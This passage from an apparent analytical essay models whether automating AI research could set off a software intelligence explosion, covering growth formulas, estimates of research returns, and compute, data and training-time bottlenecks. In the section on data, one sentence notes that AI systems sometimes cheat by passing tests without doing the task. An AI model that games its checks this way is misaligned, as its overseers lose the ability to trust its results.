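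A gradual change could still be quick, and most of the speedup could come near the end. Under Amdahl's law, automating the first half of the work at most doubles the pace of research, while going from 90% to 99% raises the maximum speedup from 10 times to 100 times. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still requires people. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the share of work requiring people would fall from 50% to between 2% and 3% in a year, and the maximum speedup would rise from 2 times to about 40 times.

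That calculation is too simple to use as a forecast. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. In OpenAI's data, agents working alone still failed most four-to-eight-hour tasks, which are far shorter than the longest horizons METR reports. Choosing a research question might take an experienced person ten minutes and still be one of the last things AI learns to do well. But the calculation shows how a company could pass through every stage of automation in little more than a year, without a sudden jump.

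Cotra and Piper go further in *Continuous doesn't mean slow*. They say that once AI can fully replace a company's staff, the company could multiply its workforce 100,000 times, and the new researchers could develop vastly superhuman systems in under a year. Chan and colleagues' central estimate of 20 million researchers would be a 100,000-fold increase only for a company that started with 200. A company that started with 2,000 would reach that increase only at the top of their range. Developing such systems in under a year would also take much more than a large workforce, because after a one-time increase in labour, however big, the faster pace of research stays the same or slows as good ideas get harder to find.

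## Whether each gain speeds up the next

The pace can rise again, though, because the automated researchers are themselves software, and they produce better software. If they find a way to run the same AI system on half as many chips, the company can run twice as many automated researchers with the same chips. Progress then accelerates only if the extra researchers more than make up for the next improvement being harder to find.

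### More researchers against harder problems

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A company with a fixed stock of chips starts with one automated researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months, and the one after that takes eighteen, which four researchers write in four and a half months. The workforce keeps growing, but each doubling takes 50% longer than the last, and progress fizzles out.

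Suppose instead that the next doubling takes only three papers, and the one after that four and a half. Two researchers finish the first in a month and a half, and four researchers finish the second in just over a month. If the pattern continues, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so in theory an infinite number of doublings fit into eight months.

Research gets harder in both versions. If each doubling took exactly twice as many papers as the last, every doubling would take two months, and progress would neither speed up nor slow down. A sceptic therefore has to show that the difficulty more than doubles each time efficiency doubles, not just that ideas are getting harder to find.

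### The growth model

Chan and colleagues use a more general formula, which economists developed to study innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) · E^λ

A is the quality of the software, usually measured as efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. E is the amount of research labour, from people or machines. The exponent λ (lambda) is the one from the previous section, where N times as much labour makes progress N^λ times as fast. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

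It is easier to see what β does after dividing both sides by A, which turns the left side into a growth rate, such as 10% a month:

growth rate = E^λ / A^β

Suppose the amount of labour stays the same. If β is 1, doubling A halves the growth rate, so the next doubling takes twice as long. If β is 0, research never gets harder.

Steady growth therefore needs more and more labour, and the ratio r = λ/β determines how much more. Each doubling of labour supports two doublings of efficiency if r is 2, but only half a doubling if r is 0.5. In the toy model, r is about 0.6 in the version that fizzles and 1.7 in the version that accelerates. The ratio measures what Yudkowsky called returns on cognitive reinvestment.

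While people do the research, labour grows only as fast as companies can hire. After full automation, twice the efficiency means twice as many copies on the same chips, so E rises in proportion to A. Putting that into the formula gives

growth rate = c · A^(λ − β),

where c is a constant. There are then three possibilities:

- If r is below 1, λ is smaller than β and growth slows. Eth and Davidson work through a case with r at 0.7 and a first doubling that takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Efficiency still rises about thirtyfold in a bit under a year.
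- If r is exactly 1, growth is steady. This would be a remarkable coincidence, although Eth and Davidson suggest that people might hold progress near this line by slowing it when it seemed too fast and encouraging it when it seemed too slow, much as governments tightened and relaxed restrictions during the COVID pandemic.
- If r is above 1, progress accelerates. With r at 3 and the same first month, the next four doublings take about 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

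The step from efficiency to labour is the weakest part of this derivation. It is fairly safe when better software lets the same AI run on less compute. When better software makes AI smarter instead, Chan and colleagues assume that doubling training efficiency produces researchers worth twice as much, an assumption they call "potentially questionable". They also note that it could be too cautious if, as Tadepalli argued, having more researchers can't make up for lower quality.

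A high r is also not enough if the product can't do the research. Eth and Davidson cite Davidson's earlier estimates that r was about 7 for computer hardware in general and 5 for graphics chips. Both estimates may be too high, and they count all research spending, not only labour. Chips improved very quickly, but better chips didn't increase the number of chip designers, so the industry still had to hire people. Naam's example of Intel, whose computers helped design its next chips without causing an explosion, fits this explanation.

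### From ten times faster to 365 times faster

In the worked example that reaches ten times today's pace after about 17 months, Chan and colleagues set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, so r is about 1.4 and λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of efficiency then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the current doubling time for training efficiency. The second takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and the ninth about two weeks.

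Growth becomes ten times as fast after about eight and a half doublings, because 1.31 multiplied by itself that many times is about ten. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine and add up the times:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

They stop there, but the same formula can be extended. The table shows when each speed-up factor would arrive, how much more efficient the software would have to be by then, and how much longer the formula would take to reach infinity.

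| Speed-up factor | Time since full automation | Efficiency gain needed | Time left until infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | nine and a half months | 6-fold | nine and a half months |
| 10 | 17 months | about 370-fold | about two months |
| 52 | 18.6 months | about 25,000-fold | 11 days |
| 365 | just under 19 months | about 3.7 million-fold | a day and a half |

According to the formula, the 365-fold pace arrives less than two months after the tenfold one, but it needs far more improvement, so a reader can accept the tenfold figure without accepting the 365-fold one. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms reduced the compute needed to match GPT-2's prediction error by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The tenfold pace needs a smaller gain than that, about 370-fold. The 365-fold pace needs a gain of 3.7 million, which would take two successive 700-fold improvements and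 then another of more than sevenfold, all on roughly the same chips.

The formula is also least reliable when it predicts very fast progress. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have tested such models on growth of a few per cent a year, and that a formula that predicts infinite progress in finite time must break down at some point. Some problems have to be solved in order, and chip speed is limited. The returns must also fall as software approaches physical limits. If λ − β shrank steadily from 0.39 to zero over the 22 doublings that would otherwise bring the 365-fold pace, progress would peak at about 19 times today's pace. The time needed for training and experiments would probably slow progress well before efficiency could double every nine hours.

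Even the 17-month figure depends heavily on λ as well as r. The earlier section gave reasons to doubt that λ is as high as 1.40 for a suddenly enlarged workforce. If λ were 0.5 and r stayed the same, each doubling would take 91% as long as the last. Progress would still accelerate, but it would take about 44 months to become ten times as fast, and efficiency would have to rise about 15 million-fold. This is a serious problem for the worked example, because when a field has grown steadily, the ratio of λ to β is much easier to estimate than either number alone.

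The starting pace also matters, and the worked example's is probably too slow. It begins at today's pace, which assumes that replacing a few thousand people with millions of automated researchers would not immediately speed up progress. Eth and Davidson guess that efficiency would double every month or two soon after full automation. If the first doubling took a month and a half, with the same λ and β, progress would pass ten times today's pace after about four and a half months.

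### Estimating r

Nobody can observe r after full automation yet, so researchers estimate it from historical data. They divide the growth rate of efficiency in a field by the growth rate of research effort. For computer algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson cite a study in which the typical algorithm became 28% more efficient each year on large problems. American programming jobs and computer science degrees, a proxy for research effort, grew by around 7% a year. This gives an r of about 4, though Eth and Davidson say the estimate needs "an especially large grain of salt".

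Epoch AI has done more careful versions for particular fields, which Eth and Davidson also use. Its central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. The other estimates vary widely:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method for allocating limited resources | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error from less data | 1.6 |
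| Solving logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson then adjust for what these studies leave out. Post-training and methods that let a model think faster might raise r by up to a factor of two, and new abilities might double it again, so they put r between 1 and 4. They then lower the range to 0.5 to 2, because the historical gains came while computing power was growing, and a software intelligence explosion would have to happen without that growth. They conclude that an explosion is "at least decently likely" but that nobody can be confident either way.

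The final range includes both rapid acceleration and progress that clearly fizzles out, and its edges are based on guesswork at least as much as on data. It shows that acceleration is a reasonable possibility but can't show that it is the likely result.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill produced the estimates behind the worked example. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central values for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, with 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. All three central values are above 1, which implies acceleration, but only the last interval excludes values below 1, which would imply a fizzle.

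Those intervals don't cover every source of error. Ho and Whitfill measure research labour by counting the different people who published papers in a field, which can miss contributors from outside the field. If efficiency doubles every year while the number of authors grows by 50%, the calculation gives an r of 1.7. But if engineers in neighbouring fields also helped, and the real workforce doubled every year, r would be only 1. The calculation could also underestimate r, if many of the counted authors contributed little and the number who did useful work grew more slowly than the total.

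The growth in computing power that may have inflated λ causes a more predictable error in r. The transformer, the design behind most language models, brings large gains with a lot of training compute but fairly small ones with little. If gains due to more chips are counted as the result of people's work, the estimate of r is too high for a world where the stock of chips stays fixed.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid part of this problem by counting computing power for experiments as research effort, along with people. They put the growth of both efficiency and effort at threefold a year, which gives an r of exactly 1. But published estimates of efficiency growth differ enough that the same method can put r above or below 1. One recent estimate for the whole development process is tenfold a year, which would raise r to 2.1. Another study, of pre-training (the main training run), found growth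 of 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold at the largest scale, which would lower r to about 0.4 and 0.8 respectively.

Most of the estimates, including Ho and Whitfill's, are also based on the cost of training a model, but the size of an automated workforce depends on the cost of running one. Chan and colleagues say nobody knows whether r is similar for both. The price of running a model at a given level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, and better software accounts for much of the drop. This may mean that r is higher for running costs, but a fair comparison would also have to account for how fast the effort to reduce them grew.

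Whatever r is today, it has to fall eventually. Eth and Davidson conclude from this that the sooner companies automate AI research, the more improvements will be left to discover, and the more likely r is to still be above 1. They see no reason why the limit should lie just above human ability, since people are probably only the first animals clever enough to do science, not the cleverest possible.

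### How strong the loop is today

The condition that r must exceed 1 applies after full automation. For now, people still do much of the work, so a gain in efficiency adds less to research than it would after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues measure this partial feedback with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%. For example, if 1% more researchers make 0.5% more discoveries, the elasticity is 0.5.

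The loop runs from more efficient algorithms to more capable AI, from there to more research, and then back to more efficient algorithms. Its strength is the product of the elasticities along the way, so one weak link weakens the whole loop. Progress accelerates without extra outside inputs when

(returns to research effort) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to efficiency) > 1.

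The returns to research effort are r, which Cunningham and colleagues set at 1.

The response of capability to efficiency is the best measured of the three. Capability is measured here by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. In past data, 1% more training compute went with an increase of about 0.065 points. If better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, doubling efficiency raises the score by about four and a half points. Dividing 0.065 points by 1% gives an elasticity of 6.5.

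How much research effort rises with capability is the hardest of the three numbers to measure. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. The other two numbers imply that the company would have to get at least 15% more research done with the newer model to keep progress from slowing. At that rate, the four and a half points from doubling efficiency would almost double research effort, which is what the next doubling requires when r is 1.

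Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual productivity gain has been about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its first coding agent. There was then no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026, Anthropic's researchers were estimating a fourfold increase in productivity, which is about what 9% per point compounds to over 16 points. Meeting the threshold would have required about a ninefold increase.

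If each point adds 9% to research effort, doubling efficiency raises that effort by 47%. This speeds up research, but not enough to sustain the acceleration without more people or chips. The true figure is probably lower. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, and it covers only the work people do, which is part of what research requires. The researchers were also describing Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview scores higher, the same increase is spread over more points, so each point adds less.

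However, an average since February 2025 may hide a recent change. For example, if the first eight points raised productivity by a factor of 1.4, the other eight must have raised it by a factor of about 2.9 to reach fourfold. That is 14% a point, almost at the threshold. Nobody has published the data to check this, but Cunningham and colleagues think the response is growing. They observe that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

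Research effort should respond more strongly to efficiency gains as machines take over more tasks. Under full automation, in the simple model, a 1% gain in efficiency adds 1% to the workforce, and the three-part condition becomes r > 1 again. At 9% a point, a 1% gain adds a little under 0.6% to research effort.

Passing the threshold wouldn't guarantee a long acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will help with some parts of training much more than others. For example, if two necessary processes each use half of the compute, and AI cuts what one of them needs to a tenth, the total falls to 55% of what it was. Further improvements to that process can never bring the total below 50%, so progress stalls until AI starts helping with the other process too. Some improvements also have little room to continue. If the code that performs the basic calculations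 already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, it can only become twice as fast.

A METR experiment gives some idea of how quickly the easy gains run out. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that hobbyists compete to train as fast as possible. Each 1% speedup costs roughly $2,500 in human labour, according to interviews with contributors. The agents found their first improvements for less, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that spending more on running today's agents adds little to the feedback loop. That conclusion rests on a single agent run on one task that people had already optimised heavily, so it may not apply to the less polished software inside companies.

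The gains might also be confined to a narrow range of abilities. Cunningham and colleagues think that self-sustaining acceleration is more likely to come first in tasks that a computer can check, including programming, mathematics and improving training algorithms. A company's algorithms could then improve faster and faster while its models got better at messy work no more quickly than before. This would be enough for the loop, which needs only the abilities that help with AI research.

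### Whether the loop is five to ten times too weak

Some sceptics think the loop is much weaker than these figures suggest. Naam (2026) wrote in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away". He charts the loop's strength using the model from Cunningham and colleagues, but their own figures of 9% and 15% suggest that it would need to be less than twice as strong to sustain itself.

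The model can produce a gap as large as Naam's if the calculation starts from spending instead of staff surveys. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this as another way to measure how research effort responds to capability. They cite evidence that one extra point on the index is worth as much as running 16% to 35% more copies of an AI model. How much those copies add to research depends on the share of its research budget that the company spends on running them. If that share is a tenth, the three-part product is between 0.1 and 0.2, so the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to reach the threshold. Assuming that r is 1, the company would have to spend between half and all of its research budget on running AI researchers to reach it.

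The two methods disagree so much partly because survey respondents estimated their own output. A researcher who writes code four times as fast still waits for the same experiments. Spending is a better guide to how much AI matters to research as a whole, but only if companies divide their budgets sensibly, and budgets may not keep up with a new tool that improves every few months.

The economics writer Noah Smith, who published Naam's article on his blog, sums up Naam's argument in four points in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026): AI can automate only short pieces of research, each gain in capability should speed up research by less than the last, faster progress will take exponentially more chips and money, and there was no sign yet that progress had accelerated.

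Naam's last point has held up least well, because less than six weeks after the article, METR published its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Naam's other points are harder to dismiss. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose analysis Smith also describes, accept that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress takes more resources than the last, and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. In the toy model, however, the resources needed for each unit rise even when progress runs away. Their finding therefore counts against an explosion only if those needs rise faster than AI adds to the research effort.

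In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert argues that adding agents and computing power to a problem brings more repetition and waste, so progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. In the growth model, this would mean that λ gets smaller as the workforce grows. METR's NanoGPT result fits that view, since the agents gained little from extra spending after the first few thousand dollars.

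People who expect an explosion respond mainly by citing METR's report on Anthropic. Mowshowitz stresses that it found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, and says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also calls the central finding significant, but notes that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks.

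This is good evidence that AI is speeding up research, and it makes Naam's view that the loop is very weak less plausible. But METR didn't measure the strength of the loop. A company could double its pace once by giving everyone good coding agents, even if each later model added less than the one before.

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, thinks AI may be as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or possibly a couple of months. In passages that Smith quotes, he compares AI research with mathematics, where models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but have since solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. In both fields, he says, AI can check its answers, practise thousands of times, and very persistently combine ideas from neighbouring areas. He adds that models already work about ten times as fast as people.

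The comparison with mathematics is a strong reason to expect automation soon, even though the models in Epoch AI's October test mostly failed to invent a good training method. It is a weaker reason to expect each gain to speed up the next. Patel describes AI as finding a lot of low-hanging fruit, but the faster AI makes these easy discoveries, the sooner they run out. His argument supports a burst of progress, though how long the burst lasts still depends on r.

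### Why the pace alone doesn't reveal the loop

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for a disease, to compare how much an improvement adds to later research with how much harder further progress has become. Suppose a better model could make research 10% more productive, but only half of that benefit survives testing, review and integration into the next model. If the improvement also makes further progress 4% harder, the reproduction number is 5 divided by 4, or 1.25, and the gains build on each other. If only a third of the benefit survives, the number is about 0.8 and the gains die away. A company could therefore raise this number by fixing slow code review, without making its models smarter.

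More chips or more staff can speed up progress without changing this number. Burtsev concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop. The loop might already be strong enough to amplify itself while progress still looks ordinary. In the worked example from Chan and colleagues, where an explosion is certain, the pace of progress takes nine and a half months after full automation to double. A doubling like the one METR found would therefore appear both early in an explosion and if AI gave research a single large boost.

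The feedback within one company may also understate the total. Suppose each improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.7 further improvements at the same company and 0.4 at its rival, through published research, new tools and staff who change jobs. Neither company could sustain the process alone, but across the two, each improvement leads to 1.1 more. Companies have good reason to limit this exchange, and Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment suggest that it thinks sharing information could help its rivals substantially.

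The most useful missing number is probably the share of research budgets that companies spend on running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on it. OpenAI has said that the share of its research compute used for running internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months, but not what the share was. If spending followed the same pattern, a rise from 0.1% to 10% would mean the loop is about as weak as Naam says, while a rise from 0.5% to 50% would mean it could be close to sustaining itself.

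## Limits set by computing power and data

Companies have to pay for experiments as well as for running AI researchers. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about a tenth of its 2024 research and development compute for final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite this estimate and count the other nine-tenths as experiments. An automated researcher may think of an idea in minutes, but it has to be tested on chips because no theory reliably predicts whether it will help.

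The supply of chips can't grow as fast as a workforce made of software. The world's AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. In the worked example from Chan and colleagues, better software multiplies the number of automated researchers about 370-fold in 17 months, while computing power would grow a little over fivefold. Each researcher would then have about a seventieth as much computing power for experiments as at the start. Forethought's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this kind of bottleneck "one of the strongest objections" to a software intelligence explosion.

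### When thinking can replace computing

Researchers with too few chips to try everything can think harder about which experiments to run. The elasticity of substitution, σ, applies to labour and compute as well as to different research tasks. Here, σ is the percentage by which a company minimising its costs will increase its compute per researcher if compute gets 1% cheaper relative to wages.

Economists usually write the combined research effort, F, as

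F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ,

where K is compute for experiments, L is labour and γ is the weight on compute. Suppose that labour and compute start with equal weight, and that a company then gets a thousand times as much labour but no more chips.

| σ | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour | Research effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | unchanged |
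| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.83 | 10 times | about 30 times |
| 1 | 32 times | no limit |
| 2.58 | about 330 times | no limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power is below 1, adding researchers without adding computing power can't raise research effort above a ceiling. That ceiling may still be high. If progress rose in proportion to research effort, then with thirty times the effort, progress that now takes a year would take about 12 days.

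The ceiling also depends on whether computing power or researchers are scarcer at the start. Computing power at AI companies has grown faster than staff, so researchers may now be scarcer than chips. If computing power started with a weight of one tenth instead of one half, the ceiling at σ = 0.5 would be 10 instead of 2.

### Opposite answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ by examining how compute per employee changed at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek as compute got cheaper relative to wages. They had 27 observations from between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Staff numbers came from the business database PitchBook, chip prices from cloud rental rates, and wages from company accounts or, where there were none, from sources such as job adverts and salary websites.

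The estimate of σ, which measures how easily labour can replace compute, depends on how much compute a useful experiment needs. If a useful experiment takes a fixed amount of compute, the estimate is 2.58, so labour can replace compute fairly easily. If a useful experiment has to be nearly as big as the company's largest training run, the estimate is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more experiments.

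In a simplified example, the same history can give both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company responds by using a hundred times as much of it per researcher. The company seems very willing to replace people with chips, and σ is 2. But suppose its largest training run also grew a hundredfold. Each researcher then has as many full-sized experiments as before, even though each experiment costs ten times as much relative to wages. The company now seems unable to replace experiments with researchers, and σ is 0.

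Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had better data for the version with fixed-size experiments. But accounting for the size of training runs completely changed the answer, which should not have happened if that version were right. The fixed-size estimate also fell to 0.89, just below the dividing line, when they calculated chip prices differently. The estimate for full-sized experiments never rose above 0.13 in their checks.

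Whitfill and Wu's figures for research compute are the weakest part of their data. They relied on one press report, which put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute at a third of its spending on training compute, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in the same year implies that research spending was nine times training spending, though it may define research more broadly. Using the wrong ratio does no harm if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed, both of their estimates could be wrong. The estimate for full-sized experiments could be badly wrong, because it assumes that the number of such experiments a company could run stayed constant for a decade.

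### Why better algorithms may not remove the limit

If experiments keep using models of the same ability, better software relieves the shortage of chips. An algorithm that halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability also halves the compute needed for experiments on such models. If the compute needed to run the models also halves, the same chips can support twice as many automated researchers and twice as many experiments. Progress could then keep accelerating even with σ below 1.

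Better algorithms don't let a company run more experiments if each experiment has to match the largest training run. Suppose a company's research chips can handle three full-sized experiments. A better algorithm would let them handle six at the old level of ability. But the company has also used the better algorithm to train a more capable model, and testing an idea at that model's scale takes as many chips as before. The company can still run only three experiments, even though it now has twice as many researchers. Whitfill and Wu conclude that an intelligence explosion would then require discoveries to get easier as software improves, even with no increase in research effort. They find this fairly implausible, since human researchers alone could then set off an explosion.

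The company can partly avoid this limit by making its largest training run smaller. If efficiency rises fourfold, it can use half as many chips for that run, still train a model with twice the effective compute, and run six full-sized experiments on the chips that three used to need. However, its models would improve less with each step.

Chan and colleagues accept that the limited data rule out a software intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. They say nobody knows whether experiments must grow this way.

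### Getting more from the same chips

Eth and Davidson, in their Forethought article on full automation, expect automated researchers to find ways around a shortage of chips, such as running small experiments and extrapolating from the results. OpenAI's work on GPT-4 lends this approach some support, since it predicted some of the model's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But predicting how one known method behaves at a larger size is easier than predicting which of several new methods will perform best.

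Whitfill and Wu's model includes extrapolation from small experiments to full-size ones. If an experiment a thousandth of the full size is just as informative, the company can run a thousand times as many. But human researchers already extrapolate, so AI systems would have to do it better to speed up research this way. A fixed improvement would raise the ceiling only once, so AI systems would have to keep getting better at extrapolating to keep raising it.

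Automated researchers could also waste fewer experiments. They could find bugs before a run starts, study every earlier result, choose the most promising ideas and stop a run as soon as the answer is clear. If researchers currently learn nothing from nine experiments in ten, perfect choice would give them ten times as many useful experiments from the same chips. The gain could go no further, because no wasted experiments would remain.

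Some improvements need little or no compute to test, such as better prompts, better supporting software and light additional training. Researchers can also sometimes use mathematics alone to show that an algorithm is faster. Eth and Davidson suggest that AI systems might even replace machine learning with programs they design explicitly rather than train, though this is much more speculative. They concede that relying on these workarounds could make progress substantially slower than it would be with plenty of chips.

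Some of the most careful forecasts leave out these limits. An explosion occurs in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, but his model includes only the compute that runs automated researchers. He says it can't show whether a shortage of compute for experiments or training would prevent an explosion, and if either shortage is serious, the 49% figure is too high.

Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. Cunningham and colleagues describe a useful experiment in which a company would give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and measure what each team achieves. Using AI agents as the labour would make this cheaper. The company could also ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, which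 would be cheaper still. If doubling either one alone helped very little but doubling both helped a lot, σ would probably be low.

### Software gains that appear only at large scale

If the number of full-sized experiments stayed constant for ten years, as estimated, and extra researchers added nothing without more experiments, then research effort did not grow. Progress should have slowed as ideas got harder to find, but AI software kept improving quickly. Perhaps the assumptions are wrong. Eth and Davidson raise another possibility, that each increase in computing power opened up a new set of easy improvements. If so, a company with a fixed stock of chips would lose that source of progress.

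*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for this. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made the training of language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the source of this gain by removing innovations from small models and measuring how much more compute the models then needed to perform equally well. Together, all the innovations they tested made small models only 7.9 times as efficient. Adding other researchers' estimates for innovations they hadn't tested brought the total to about 76 times.

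Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a better one. They estimate by extrapolation that, at the scale of 2023's models, switching to even an early Transformer made training 352 times as efficient.

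The other large gain came from correcting a bad extrapolation. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI used fairly small models to estimate how to divide extra compute between a bigger model and more training data, and they recommended too little data. DeepMind's Chinchilla study corrected this in 2022, for a gain of about 3.7-fold at 2023's scale. Chan and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that people can already extrapolate from very small experiments. They can, but the 2020 study made an error that mattered more as models grew.

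Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct only a 3,360-fold gain, which leaves a further factor of 6.5 unexplained. Counted in doublings, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. The reconstruction extrapolates very far, since the largest model the team trained had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It also stops in 2023, before most of the recent gains from reinforcement learning.

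Cunningham and colleagues illustrate how this could affect a company with a fixed stock of chips. In their deliberately extreme formula, capability equals training compute (T) multiplied by the smaller of T and algorithm quality (A). With T at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further, to 1,000, has no effect until the company gets more chips.

They also offer the reply that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more chips every year. If their stock of chips were fixed, researchers would have good reason to look for algorithms that make better use of it, as university laboratories do to some extent now. A leading company's chips already allow very large training runs, and nobody knows how many improvements remain undiscovered at that scale.

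Scale also matters for finding ideas. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an idea with large benefits at full size may show only modest benefits in a small test, or even make a small model worse. But they detected the Transformer's growing advantage by comparing tiny models of several sizes and following the trend. Automated researchers could do the same with every new idea, though small errors in the trend grow large over a long extrapolation.

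### When models run short of examples

Models also need data to learn from, and the question is again whether anything can replace it. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress past 2028. People can write new examples but may struggle to demonstrate work they can't do themselves.

One possible replacement is an algorithm that learns more from the same data. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study arguing that most algorithmic progress has been of this kind, so data need not run short. They also cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues instead that most apparent algorithmic progress comes from better data. Some of those gains would be hard to repeat. For example, a company can remove the junk from its web text only once, though it can keep producing new material for post-training.

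The most promising replacement for human examples is the automatic checking that post-training already uses for programming and mathematics. The model doesn't need to see a solution, so it can go beyond what its human trainers know. People still have to supply good problems and reliable tests, although AI systems could increasingly help with both. Reliable tests matter because today's systems sometimes cheat, and a model may learn to pass a test without doing the task.

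Much of AI research suits automated trial and error, since an agent can change some training code and measure whether the model learns faster. Biology suits it much less well. One copy of a model running one-minute coding tests can get more than 500,000 results in a year, while one laboratory bench running week-long experiments on living cells gets 52, and those results are noisier and cost more.

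AI progress could therefore be very fast and very uneven. Cunningham and colleagues imagine AI solving long-standing problems in mathematics and making breakthroughs in computational chemistry while progress in messier fields stays slow. But they also describe how the gains could spread. A system good only at improving algorithms might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, and a model would then learn much more from the few dozen results a laboratory bench might produce in a year.

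## Steps that take a fixed amount of time

Learning more from each result doesn't make the results arrive sooner. In AI research, the longest wait is usually for the main training run, which can take three months or more. If every better model needed a run of that length, a company could not produce a better model every day, even with millions of excellent researchers and plenty of chips for their experiments.

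### Why the length of each turn matters

Ord uses the term "generation time", borrowed from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions, for how long one turn of the feedback loop takes. The standard growth model leaves generation time out, so every improvement starts helping with the next one immediately. This is how the worked example from Chan and colleagues can reach infinity 19 months after full automation.

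In one of Ord's examples, an AI system's ability, A, grows at a rate of A². Suppose that A starts at 2 and that we measure time in turns of the loop. If growth is smooth, A reaches infinity after half a turn. If the gain arrives only at the end of each turn, A is 6 after one turn, 42 after two, 1,806 after three and about 3.3 million after four. That is still extremely fast, but A always remains finite. Larger gains per turn wouldn't change this, because a finite number of finite gains can't add up to infinity.

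A loop can therefore reach infinity by a particular date only if its turns keep getting shorter, and do so quickly enough. Ord proves exactly what this takes. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of successive turns, and let ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ and so on be the amounts they add to A. Then A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

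For the total gain to become infinite in a finite time, the loop must complete infinitely many turns in that time, and the gains from those turns must not add up to a finite number. If each turn gains half as much as the one before, the total stays finite however fast the loop runs.

Ord illustrates the theorem with a series that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose AI systems take over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The systems then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on:

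2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

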